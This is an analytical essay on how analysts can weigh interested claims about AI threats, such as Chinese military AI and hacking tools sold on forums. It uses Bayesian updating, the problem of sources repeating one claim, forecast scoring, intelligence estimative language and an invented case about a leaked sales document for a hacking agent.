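American officials often describe China's military AI by quoting Chinese strategy papers, which state ambitions. For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick read dozens of Chinese journal articles by officers and defence specialists, who worried about poor data, about sensors and networks that an enemy could disrupt, and about how to test systems well enough to trust them. China last fought a war in 1979, so it has little recent combat data to learn from.

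These complaints are more believable than boasts, though some may be requests for money. Most of the articles predate the recent jump in Chinese language models.

Purchases are harder to exaggerate. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 AI contracts in Chinese military procurement records from 2020, and estimated in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) that the armed forces were spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was a large sum, but far below the totals in circulation. In 2025 Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou counted 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024, with awards going to 1,560 organisations. Many were universities or young private companies, which a list of the big state arms makers would have missed. The two counts can't be used to calculate growth, because the studies covered different periods and searched in different ways.

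A contract shows that a unit wanted something and agreed to pay for it, but not that the thing arrived or worked, so it supports a claim somewhere around the second step of the capability ladder. These records also leave out secret contracts, which presumably include the most important systems. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and the same limit applies to them.

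### Easy to fake, and easy to hide

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued that AI is unusually well suited to bluffing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes her warning that a pretence of AI progress could lead rivals to pursue "potentially unachievable capabilities, at great effort and expense". A country might then benefit as much from appearing capable as from being so. The magazine saw signs of this in Washington's fears of an "AI gap" with China.

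Her argument fits some kinds of AI much better than others. A general can stage a drone display with hidden human pilots, and a contractor such as GoLaxy can draw an impressive diagram. An open-weight model is much harder to fake because outsiders can run it soon after its release. Developers can still choose flattering tests, which made V4 look about six months more advanced than it was. The DeepSeek episode of January 2025 was nearly the reverse of Cummings's case. The model was real, and the exaggeration came mostly from people who misread a footnoted cost figure. Other developers soon built models of the same kind, so nobody wasted a fortune imitating something impossible.

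Foreign testers could also lose the open weights they use to check claims about Chinese models. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights in July, so UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few of their usual tests and based their overall score for the model on one benchmark. If Chinese companies decide to keep their best models private, foreign testers will face such limits more often, or will have nothing to test.

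These comparisons include only models that their developers chose to show. American companies have held models back for months, so the American lead could be larger than it looks. Chinese companies and the Chinese military could be doing the same, which would make the lead smaller.

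## How much should a claim from an interested source change an estimate?

When outsiders can't test a system, the seller's claims may be the only evidence about it. An analyst who believes every claim will overestimate many threats, but one who ignores them all loses some information. Bayes' rule shows how much each claim should change the estimate.

### The rule and an invented seller

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, the analyst multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

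new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, CIA analyst Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. Zlotnick, who took part in the agency's research on Bayes' rule, liked that analysts estimating this ratio had to judge only the evidence, without defending their earlier opinions about war.

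Suppose that a seller on a criminal forum advertises an AI tool that breaks into hospital networks by itself. A contractor describing its product to a client, as GoLaxy did, is in a similar position. The numbers here are illustrative. Before reading the advertisement, the analyst thinks that one such seller in ten has a tool that works. A seller with a working tool makes the claim with probability 0.95. A seller without one makes it with probability 0.60, because boasting is free and may bring in money. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58.

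Suppose 100 out of 1,000 sellers have a working tool, and 95 of them claim to have one. Of the 900 who don't, 540 make the same claim. Only 95 of the 635 claims are then true, so a seller's claim raises the estimated chance that it has a working tool from 10 per cent to only about 15.

Researchers then obtain the tool and run it on their own network. A working tool passes this test with probability 0.80 and a useless one with probability 0.05, a ratio of 16. Of the 95 working tools, 76 pass, as do 27 of the 540 useless ones. If the tool passes, the estimated chance that it works is therefore 76 out of 103, or about 74 per cent.

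| What the analyst knows | Latest likelihood ratio | Probability that the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this seller | | 10% |
| The seller makes the claim | 1.58 | 15% |
| The seller makes the claim and the tool passes the test | 16 | 74% |
| The seller makes the claim and the tool fails the test | 0.21 | 4% |
| The seller does not make the claim | 0.125 | 1% |

An analyst who decides that the seller's claim is worthless as evidence should go back to the earlier estimate of 10 per cent, not to zero. Sceptics often miss this when they catch a company exaggerating.

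Silence from this seller would be stronger evidence against a working tool than the claim is for one, because nearly every seller with a working tool would boast about it. Silence is weaker evidence when a government hides its weapons, because it would keep quiet whether or not it had one. But whenever an observation raises an estimate, its absence has to lower the estimate at least a little. The Air Force broke this rule in 1961 in its reasoning about suspected Soviet launch sites.

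The CIA applied Bayes' rule to current intelligence questions in the mid-1970s. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes a case much like the invented seller's. An analyst thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Israel was planning a major attack on Syria. Israel's finance minister then described the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst judged that the minister would say this with probability 0.99 if an attack was coming and 0.80 if not, so the estimate rose to 12 per cent.

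People don't naturally update this way. In an experiment reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), 500 people guessed which of two decks a card came from. They treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was and strong evidence as weaker than it was, but made no clear error with evidence about as strong as the seller's claim. The independent test is well inside the range that people underrate. On the study's fitted curve, people would treat its ratio of 16 as about 7. An analyst who did that would put the tool at 54 per cent after the test instead of 74. Guessing decks is very different from intelligence work, though the same pattern appeared in sports betting and financial markets.

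### Three reports of one claim

Suppose a security company's blog, a trade magazine and a ministry briefing all repeat the seller's claim. An analyst who treats them as three independent sources will multiply the odds by 1.58 three times and get about 31 per cent. The estimate should still be 15 per cent, because all three reports depend on the same advertisement. With ten such copies, the same mistake would raise the estimate to 92 per cent without anyone having tried the tool.

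*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013) tested whether people double-count information that reaches them through several sources. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the 12 directly, but saw the others only through three intermediaries, each of which had averaged one of them with the 12, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants could work out the original four numbers, which average 7.75. Simply averaging the numbers on the screen gives 9.9, because the 12 is included in all of them. A considerable share of participants made this kind of error, and higher pay for accuracy didn't eliminate it.

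Experiments with news stories are less consistent. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, showed 240 people invented articles about Japan's economy. Four optimistic articles citing different experts made readers 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than one article did, and four citing the same expert made them 13 points more confident. A later attempt to repeat the study failed, according to the entry *The Illusion of Consensus* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) found that people gave repeated claims less weight when the shared source was obvious, but still gave them some. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, a study of 78 American adults, again found that most people were insensitive to whether claims came from one source or several.

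The shared source is seldom obvious in threat reporting. The analyst in the hospital story saw a magazine article, not the forum advertisement it was based on. Schweitzer's office asked analysts who noticed overlapping items to rate only one, which works if someone has traced each item to its original observer.

Analysts can also give real corroboration too little weight. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, report that people don't recognise how strong two weak signs of a rare event can be together. If only one tool in a hundred works, a tool that passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 16 still has only about a 14 per cent chance of working. Passing a second, equally strong test with independent errors raises that to about 72 per cent.

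### The most striking of twenty

Suppose twenty honest teams measure the same tool, whose true score is 50, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average will be close to 50. The highest of the twenty scores will be about 69 on average, or 1.87 standard deviations too high, according to a University of Washington table. A journalist who covers only the highest score will overstate the tool's ability by about 19 points on average, even though every team was honest.

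Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied the same problem in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint whoever picks it. They recommend using Bayesian methods to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and noisy estimates further. For example, if tools of this kind average 50 and typically differ from one another by only 5 points, the analyst should keep a fifth of a reported score's distance from the average, so a reported 69 becomes about 54.

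Selective reporting can make even a good test much less informative. A useless tool passes the researchers' test only 5 per cent of the time, but if twenty teams each run it independently and only a pass makes the news, a useless tool has a 64 per cent chance of producing a headline. A working tool will almost certainly produce one. The headline therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.56 instead of 16, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than the seller's own claim. It raises the estimate from 15 per cent to 22 per cent, instead of to 74 per cent. Anyone who saw all twenty results, with one pass and nineteen failures, would conclude that the tool almost certainly didn't work.

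Readers see only the headline. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which some people corrected fully for information hidden from them by selection, but many ignored it.

### Why an interested claim carries any information

The seller's claim is weak evidence because sellers without a working tool make it with probability 0.60. It would be stronger evidence if anything made such false claims rarer.

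Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it without expense or penalty and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an adviser who knows the truth but whose goals differ slightly from the decision-maker's. They showed that the adviser can credibly reveal only which range the truth lies in, and that the decision-maker learns more when their goals are closer.

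Suppose that a threat is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100, and that an agency always wants the government to prepare for ten points more than the true size. If the government believed exact figures, the agency would add ten to each one, so the government can't believe them. But the agency can still credibly say "low" for threats below 30 and "high" for those above. The government then prepares for the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At exactly 30, the agency wants preparations for 40, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers 15 for smaller threats and 65 for larger ones, so it has no reason to lie. If the agency wanted 25 or more extra points, the government could learn nothing even from these two words.

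In this example, "low" narrows the threat to a 30-point range, while "high" leaves a 70-point range. A reassuring statement from a source that gains from alarm is therefore more informative than an alarming one. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, advisers who want exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, but talk between parties with directly opposed interests conveys no information.

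Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can hide facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because buyers can check. Suppose every developer has a test score from 1 to 10 and chooses whether to publish it. Those with a 10 will publish. Buyers will then assume that a silent developer scored 9 or lower, so developers with a 9 will publish to avoid looking worse than they are, and so on down the scale. In the end only developers with the lowest score have any reason to hide it, so buyers are right to assume that a silent developer has that score.

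Buyers can draw a conclusion from an unpublished score only if they know the developer has one and publishing it has no downside for the developer. A company may withhold the technical details of an attack to protect a victim, for example, so an analyst can't conclude much from their absence.

Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom showed that if they can absorb only a few results, the salesman will report the most favourable few. A sensible buyer then assumes that every result left out was no better than the worst one reported. The same assumption is also sensible when reading a developer's own benchmark table. DeepSeek's V4, for example, looked much closer to American models on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's.

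According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cheap talk and checkable disclosure are the ends of a continuum. Most claims about AI are in between, since companies can lie but may lose customers or face regulators if caught. Suppose the forum seller offers to let a third party hold the payment until the tool has worked. If sellers with working tools make this offer with probability 0.80 and other sellers with probability 0.10, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the offer alone raises the estimated probability that the tool works from 10 to 47 per cent. The Chinese hacking company i-Soon was in a similar position because its clients could see whether they had got into an inbox.

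Admissions against interest are strong evidence because a source is much less likely to make them if they are false. Suppose a seller admits that its tool fails on networks with up-to-date software. The seller might admit this with probability 0.30 if the tool does fail there, but only 0.02 if it doesn't. An analyst who had put the chance of this limitation at 50 per cent should now put it at about 94 per cent. The admission doesn't make the rest of the advertisement true, and a seller may admit a small fault to make a large claim more believable. An admission can also be in the source's interest, as when the Social Design Agency pointed out a weakness that its proposed research institute would fix.

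### Deciding what to spend

A defence can be worth buying against a threat that probably isn't real. Suppose that protecting a hospital costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 units. The expected loss is 20 times the probability of the attack, so the defence pays for itself whenever that probability is above 5 per cent. At 15 per cent, the expected loss is 3 units, three times the cost, so the defence can be justified without claiming that the attack is likely.

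This defence was already worth buying at 10 per cent, before the seller made any claim. By raising the estimate to 15 per cent, the claim would have changed the decision about a defence costing 2.5, which is worth buying only above 12.5 per cent. A defence costing 5 is worth buying only above 25 per cent, so the correct estimate doesn't justify it, but the analyst who counted one advertisement three times and got 31 per cent would buy it.

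These sums assume that a working tool means an attack on the hospital. If only a quarter of working tools would be used against it, the chance of a loss is under 4 per cent, and even the cheapest defence would cost more than it could be expected to save. The calculation needs the probability of a loss, which is at the top of the capability ladder, several steps above a claim about what a tool can do.

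An analyst who worries that officials will ignore a low estimate can give the threshold for action with it: "There is a 15 per cent chance of this attack, and protection pays for itself above 5 per cent." Some people defend exaggeration, saying that officials act only on alarming numbers. They have a point, since officials may hear "15 per cent" as "no", and Lin found that policymakers have little use for very uncertain assessments. But a false estimate of 74 per cent would justify buying the expensive defence, which costs 5, as well as the cheap one, and would take money from defences against threats that other analysts had described honestly.

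Exaggeration also makes later warnings less useful. Suppose an agency warns of twenty threats, each with a true probability of 15 per cent. Defending against all of them costs 20 units and saves 60, because about three turn out to be real. Officials who were told "15 per cent" each time got what they expected, but officials who were told "74 per cent" expected about fifteen attacks and have good reason to discount the next warning. If the agency comes to warn of 95 per cent of real threats and 90 per cent of imaginary ones, its warning will raise a 10 per cent estimate only to 10.5. Zlotnick wanted to know whether Bayes' rule could help analysts foresee surprises "without chronic resort to cry-wolf false alarms". False alarms can also lead forecasters to overcorrect, as they did after the missile gap.

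### Where the method fails

Nobody knows what share of sellers like this one have working tools, so the 10 per cent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Starting estimate | After the claim | After the claim and a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 74% |
| 30% | 40% | 92% |

The starting estimate may matter less for the decision. After the seller's claim, the cheap defence is worth buying for anyone who started above about 3 per cent, so people who disagree about whether to start at 10 or 30 per cent don't need to settle that first. Someone who started at 1 per cent should wait for the test.

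Better base rates would require a record of many claims and how they turned out. Forecasters could also use that record to grade their probabilities with measures such as Brier scores. The AI claims that outsiders have checked so far are a poor sample because people tend to check the famous ones. A base rate for AI also goes out of date quickly. Zlotnick noted that evidence about a government's policy in January has less bearing on its policy in February, and a test of an AI model likewise has less bearing on the model that replaces it.

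The other inputs are judgements too, and an analyst's opinion can enter the calculation twice. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who reported seeing missiles near Havana in 1962. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would begin with low odds, and might then dismiss the refugees as unreliable for the same reason. Some analysts in Schweitzer's project chose their probabilities to get the result they wanted. The office almost entirely stopped this by removing analysts' names from the charts of their estimates. Schweitzer also warned against reading more precision into the numbers than the judgements behind them could support.

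Deliberate deception is a harder problem because a deceiver can tailor evidence to the analyst's methods. If analysts trust admissions of weakness, the deceiver can invent some. If they count bombers at an air show, the deceiver can fly the same ten past twice, as the Soviets apparently did in 1955. The likelihood ratio for an observation depends on how much the other side controlled it. If the forum seller supplies the test network and can rig it so that a useless tool passes 60 per cent of the time, the ratio drops from 16 to 1.3, and a pass raises the estimate from 15 per cent to only 19.

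## Which practices improve threat estimates, and how would they apply to AI?

If an analyst gives a seller's claim a 15 per cent chance of being true, nobody can check that estimate by itself, because things with a 15 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Outsiders can check a record of a few hundred such estimates, and since about 2010 psychologists have used these records to learn which habits make estimates more accurate. Some of the methods that intelligence agencies teach most widely have done poorly in tests.

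### Keeping score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability stated for each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose three analysts judge the same ten claims about AI tools, and two of the claims prove true.

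| Analyst | Stated probabilities | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every claim | (2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.49) ÷ 10 | 0.41 |
| B | 20% for every claim | (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| C | 60% for the two true claims, 10% for the rest | (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.01) ÷ 10 | 0.04 |

Analyst B is perfectly calibrated, since 20 per cent of the claims were true, but gives no help to anyone deciding which tools to worry about. Analyst C can tell the true claims from the false ones, an ability that researchers call discrimination. The score combines the two qualities:

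Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance depends only on the share of claims that were true, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three analysts. The rest of A's score is calibration error, which is (0.7 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.25. C has a calibration error of 0.04, because both of the claims rated 60 per cent came true and none of those rated 10 per cent did. C is worse calibrated than B but far more useful, because C rated the true claims higher than the false ones.

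The score also penalises analysts for overstating or understating what they believe. An analyst who believes 20 per cent but says 70 per cent to get attention should expect to score 0.41 instead of 0.16. The same analyst should expect 0.20 after saying zero to sound reassuring.

However, the Brier score gives a missed attack the same penalty as an equally large false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) remark in *Judging political judgment* that an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public praise. The difference in harm between the two errors should affect decisions about spending, not the probability estimate.

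### Words and numbers

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the board that approved it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official told him that he and his colleagues had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

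In 1961 a general put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30 per cent, but the estimate reached President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

Kent proposed fixed meanings for five phrases, with "probable" at about 75 per cent and "almost certain" at about 93. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted, and he gave up on an official list. Wark then surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, and found that they broadly agreed on what "likely" meant but not on what "possible" meant. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA.

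American agencies got a common standard only after the attacks of September 11 and the Iraq estimate. The National Intelligence University traces it to a 2004 law that told the agencies to evaluate how well their reports expressed uncertainty. The standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, dates from 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the office that coordinates the agencies and gives seven bands:

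| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts to describe a source's motives and possible bias, to weigh alternative explanations, and to say what new evidence would change their minds. Agencies must review their reports against these standards every year. But the directive doesn't require them to record whether their forecasts came true, so an agency could follow every rule and never learn that the events it calls "likely" happen only 40 per cent of the time.

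The bands work only if readers know them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. When the statements used words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by an average of 32 per cent. Adding the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap to 66 per cent. Adding a link to the table of definitions helped very little.

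In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 Canadians and Americans an invented forecast using NATO's five-band scale, in words, numbers or both. Numbers produced closer agreement between sender and receiver than words did, and adding words to the numbers didn't help further.

Even a reader who knows the bands may not learn enough from them to make a decision. A hospital defence might be worth buying only if the chance of an attack is above 12.5 per cent. An analyst who believes the chance is 6 per cent and one who believes it is 19 per cent would both write "very unlikely", though the hospital should buy the defence only if the second analyst is right.

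These experiments show that readers understand numbers better. Testing whether analysts who use numbers are also more accurate requires a record of outcomes.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence agencies don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so can't know what biases they have. One exception was a division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa gave numerical probabilities for the forecasts in internal versions of their reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 of these forecasts, from 2005 to 2011, with what happened.

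The forecasts were very good. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened. Discrimination was 0.182 out of a possible 0.240, and calibration error was only 0.016. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

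The forecasts were also too cautious, especially on hard and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10 cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They also warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records, since it would make an overconfident agency's errors worse.

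The main result leaves out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because they were too vague for anyone to say clearly whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes included them with partial scores, the average rose only to 0.090. Tetlock and Mellers raised a more serious doubt, that the questions may have been easy. Nearly all the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, over half earned perfect or almost perfect scores, and the experts who rated the questions' difficulty already knew the answers.

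In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. They found no evidence that easy topics explained the results. The analysts did as well on the key judgements at the front of their reports as on the rest, and were again underconfident.

The Canadian results are good evidence that a working agency can track the accuracy of its forecasts, but weaker evidence about AI. A forecaster can do well on questions about war in the next six months by expecting little change, whereas people who expected little change in AI have mostly been wrong.

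### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to run experiments on its volunteers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

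The table gives second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period a question was open. The project published its scores on a scale from 0 to 2, and they are halved here to match the scale above.

| Forecasters | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.195 |
| Alone, trained | 0.18 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.14 |
| "Superforecasters" in elite teams | 0.095 |

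The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that it improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years they studied. The gain was modest, but the training took less than an hour.

Random assignment makes the results for training and teamwork convincing. But the superforecasters, the best 2 per cent of the first year's forecasters, were all put in elite teams, so there was no equally skilled group to compare them with. Their scores show that forecasting skill lasts from one year to the next, but not how much the elite teams added to it.

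*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the participants and found that those who updated often tended to be more accurate. This correlation may exist only because people who update often are more interested in the question.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project gained more from combining forecasts carefully than from taking a simple average. One technique is to move the average further from 50 per cent. If five people each hold a different clue and each say 70 per cent, their clues together justify a higher figure. But most reporting on AI threats is closer to a case where all five have read the same leaked slide. They then have only one clue between them, and the adjustment makes the forecast more confident without correcting any mistake they share.

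A good record on geopolitics is also no guarantee with AI. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most.

### Competing hypotheses and letter grades

Many agencies teach the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and every piece of evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits all the explanations, because it can't help to choose between them, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

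Experiments on the method have been discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues tested it in 2008 on professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence, and found that it reduced confirmation bias only among those without intelligence experience. In a 2018 experiment by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, 50 intelligence analysts judged probabilities in a problem with a known answer. Those who had just learned the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but their final judgements were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no special method. A separate analysis of how the same analysts worked found that many of those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

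One reason may be that the grid records whether evidence fits an explanation, but not how strongly the evidence supports it or how likely the explanation was to begin with. However, Mandel and colleagues cut the error by 61 per cent with simple arithmetic after the analysts had given their estimates. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts.

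These were small studies of artificial problems, and the method may have benefits they didn't measure, such as leaving a record that a colleague can challenge. Team B was a larger attempt to get a second opinion, but its organisers chose members whose views they already knew. Neither the studies nor Team B is a good argument against considering alternatives. But agencies have taught the grid for decades without evidence that it makes estimates more accurate.

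The Admiralty system, also widely used, grades every report with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 ("confirmed") to 6 ("cannot be judged") for the information's credibility. Kent disliked it because grade 3, "possibly true", used "possibly" to mean a middling chance. The two scales are supposed to be independent, since an excellent source can pass on a doubtful story, but people tend to match them. A study of US Army exercises in the 1960s found that most reports received paired grades such as B2 or C3, so the second scale added little.

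In two experiments that Mandel and colleagues published in 2023, professional analysts (25 in one, 27 in the other) used only a report's letter and number grades to estimate how likely it was to be accurate. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers.

The system also suits AI sources badly because it gives each source a single letter for reliability. Anthropic may be highly reliable about which commands an intruder typed into its model but much less reliable about what the incident means for national security. Grade 1 requires confirmation by independent sources, and analysts get this wrong when they count several articles repeating one advertisement as separate confirmations. Studies of the system have mostly examined how analysts read the grades and haven't shown that grading improves the resulting estimates.

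### What recent proposals would change

Most recent proposals for assessing AI threats focus on who should do the assessing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request in June 2025, recommended outside assessment of developers' systems, legal protection for the researchers who carry it out, and a system for reporting incidents. A month later, the White House's *AI Action Plan* assigned CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and rival models. California's plan would reveal more about companies that operate in the state, while the federal plan also covers foreign models. However, CAISI belongs to a department whose interest in defending its own policies could bias the assessments.

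The Federation of American Scientists pays more attention to the reasoning. It proposes five questions for any AI policy: whom it treats as the relevant actor, what evidence and historical comparisons it relies on, which risk or opportunity it focuses on, what evidence would count for or against that focus, and whether the evidence will arrive in time to change course. The second question resembles the Good Judgment Project's advice to start from similar cases. The fifth is the most useful addition, because a test that finishes after the budget vote can't inform it. But none of the questions requires a probability, and without one nobody can score the answers later.

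Some writers on AI risk would leave intent out of the assessment because it is hard to say what an AI system intends. They would extend the trend in test scores to its worst plausible outcome and set the government's response to each threshold in advance. Agreeing on responses early is a good idea because it is easier than arguing over each new result. The worst-case projection is less sound because it can show what would happen if the trend continued, but not how likely the trend is to continue.

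### A procedure, and an invented leak

The procedure below combines the experimental findings with lessons from cases such as PromptLock and DeepSeek's V4. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Place each claim on the capability ladder | Inference from past cases |
| 2. Record the source's interest | Inference; ODNI requires something similar, but its effect on accuracy is unknown |
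| 3. Trace repeated reports to their origin | Partly tested: experiments show double-counting, though results for news stories vary |
| 4. Seek an independent evaluation | Inference from past cases |
| 5. State a probability, with a date and a test | Tested: readers understand numbers better than words |
| 6. Average separate estimates and publish dissent | Tested for averaging, inference for publishing dissent |
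| 7. Score the result | Partly tested: feedback improved calibration in several laboratory studies that Chang and colleagues review |
| 8. Set an expiry date | Inference from how quickly AI estimates have aged |

Suppose that in November 2026 a former employee leaks a sales document from Velmark, an invented company that sells hacking tools to governments. In the document, which dates from March, Velmark makes four claims about an AI agent called Nightjar: that it runs on a particular open-weight model, that it took over Velmark's test network in nine of ten attempts, that two governments are using it, and that it has cut one client's cost per break-in by 80 per cent. Velmark adds in a footnote that Nightjar usually fails when a security team is watching the network.

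**Step 1.** The claims concern the second, third, fourth and fifth steps of the ladder, in that order. A sales document alone can't move any of them above the first step, but this one includes a screenshot of Nightjar running, which is some evidence that Velmark has built it. The analyst can now consider four separate questions, which is better than asking whether Nightjar is "real".

**Step 2.** Velmark gains if a client believes any of the four claims. A client could ask to see the test repeated, which limits how much Velmark can exaggerate the second claim. The client would have trouble checking another government's costs. The footnote could hurt the sale, so it is more credible than the rest. The analyst notes that the leaker was in a pay dispute with Velmark and may have chosen which pages to release.

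**Step 3.** By December, two news sites, a security company's blog and a government minister have said that governments are using Nightjar. The analyst finds that all four rely on the leaked document. An invoice from a hosting company, which reached a journalist by another route, shows that Velmark rented a large number of servers in May. The six sources therefore provide only two independent pieces of evidence, the document and the invoice.

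**Step 4.** Only Velmark and its clients can access Nightjar, but anyone can download the model it runs on. A government testing body spends two weeks building its own tools around the model, which then takes over an unwatched network in four of ten attempts and a watched one in none of ten. With so few attempts, the results are compatible with true success rates of about 12 to 74 per cent on the unwatched network and up to 26 per cent on the watched one. The test still shows that a competent team could build something like Nightjar, and its results agree with the footnote, but it doesn't show that Velmark's own test went as described.

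**Step 5.** The analyst's main question is whether any government is using Nightjar, and she puts the chance at 45 per cent. She may never find out, so she also makes a forecast that somebody will be able to settle. By June 30, 2027, will a government or security company publish technical evidence of Nightjar in a real network, and will a second organisation confirm it? If Nightjar is in use, she gives this a 50 per cent chance. If it isn't, she allows 2 per cent for a mistaken identification. The forecast is then:

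0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.236, or about 24 per cent

She can also write down in advance how the answer would change her estimate of the probability that Nightjar is in use, which is now 45 per cent. Confirmed evidence would raise it to 95 per cent, and a lack of such evidence would lower it to 29 per cent. She then can't decide next summer that the lack of evidence proves how stealthy Nightjar is.

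**Step 6.** Four colleagues write down their own forecasts before any discussion. They say 10, 15, 20 and 50 per cent, and the average of all five forecasts is about 24. Nobody pushes the average towards an extreme, because all five analysts read the same leak. The assessment includes the average and notes that one analyst said 50 because he thinks Velmark rented far more servers than it would need for demonstrations. If he turns out to be right, his reason is on file, as the Army's and Navy's reasons were when researchers opened the missile estimates.

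**Step 7.** In July 2027 somebody outside the team scores the forecast. The average gets 0.06 if no evidence has appeared and 0.58 if it has, while the dissenter gets 0.25 in both cases. One result barely shows who is the better analyst, so the scores go into a file with all the others.

**Step 8.** The assessment expires on March 1, 2027, or sooner if a clearly better open-weight model comes out. Once it expires, nobody should quote the 45 per cent until the analysts have reviewed it and repeated the test. The June forecast stays on file for scoring, so nobody can quietly replace it if it turns out to be bad.

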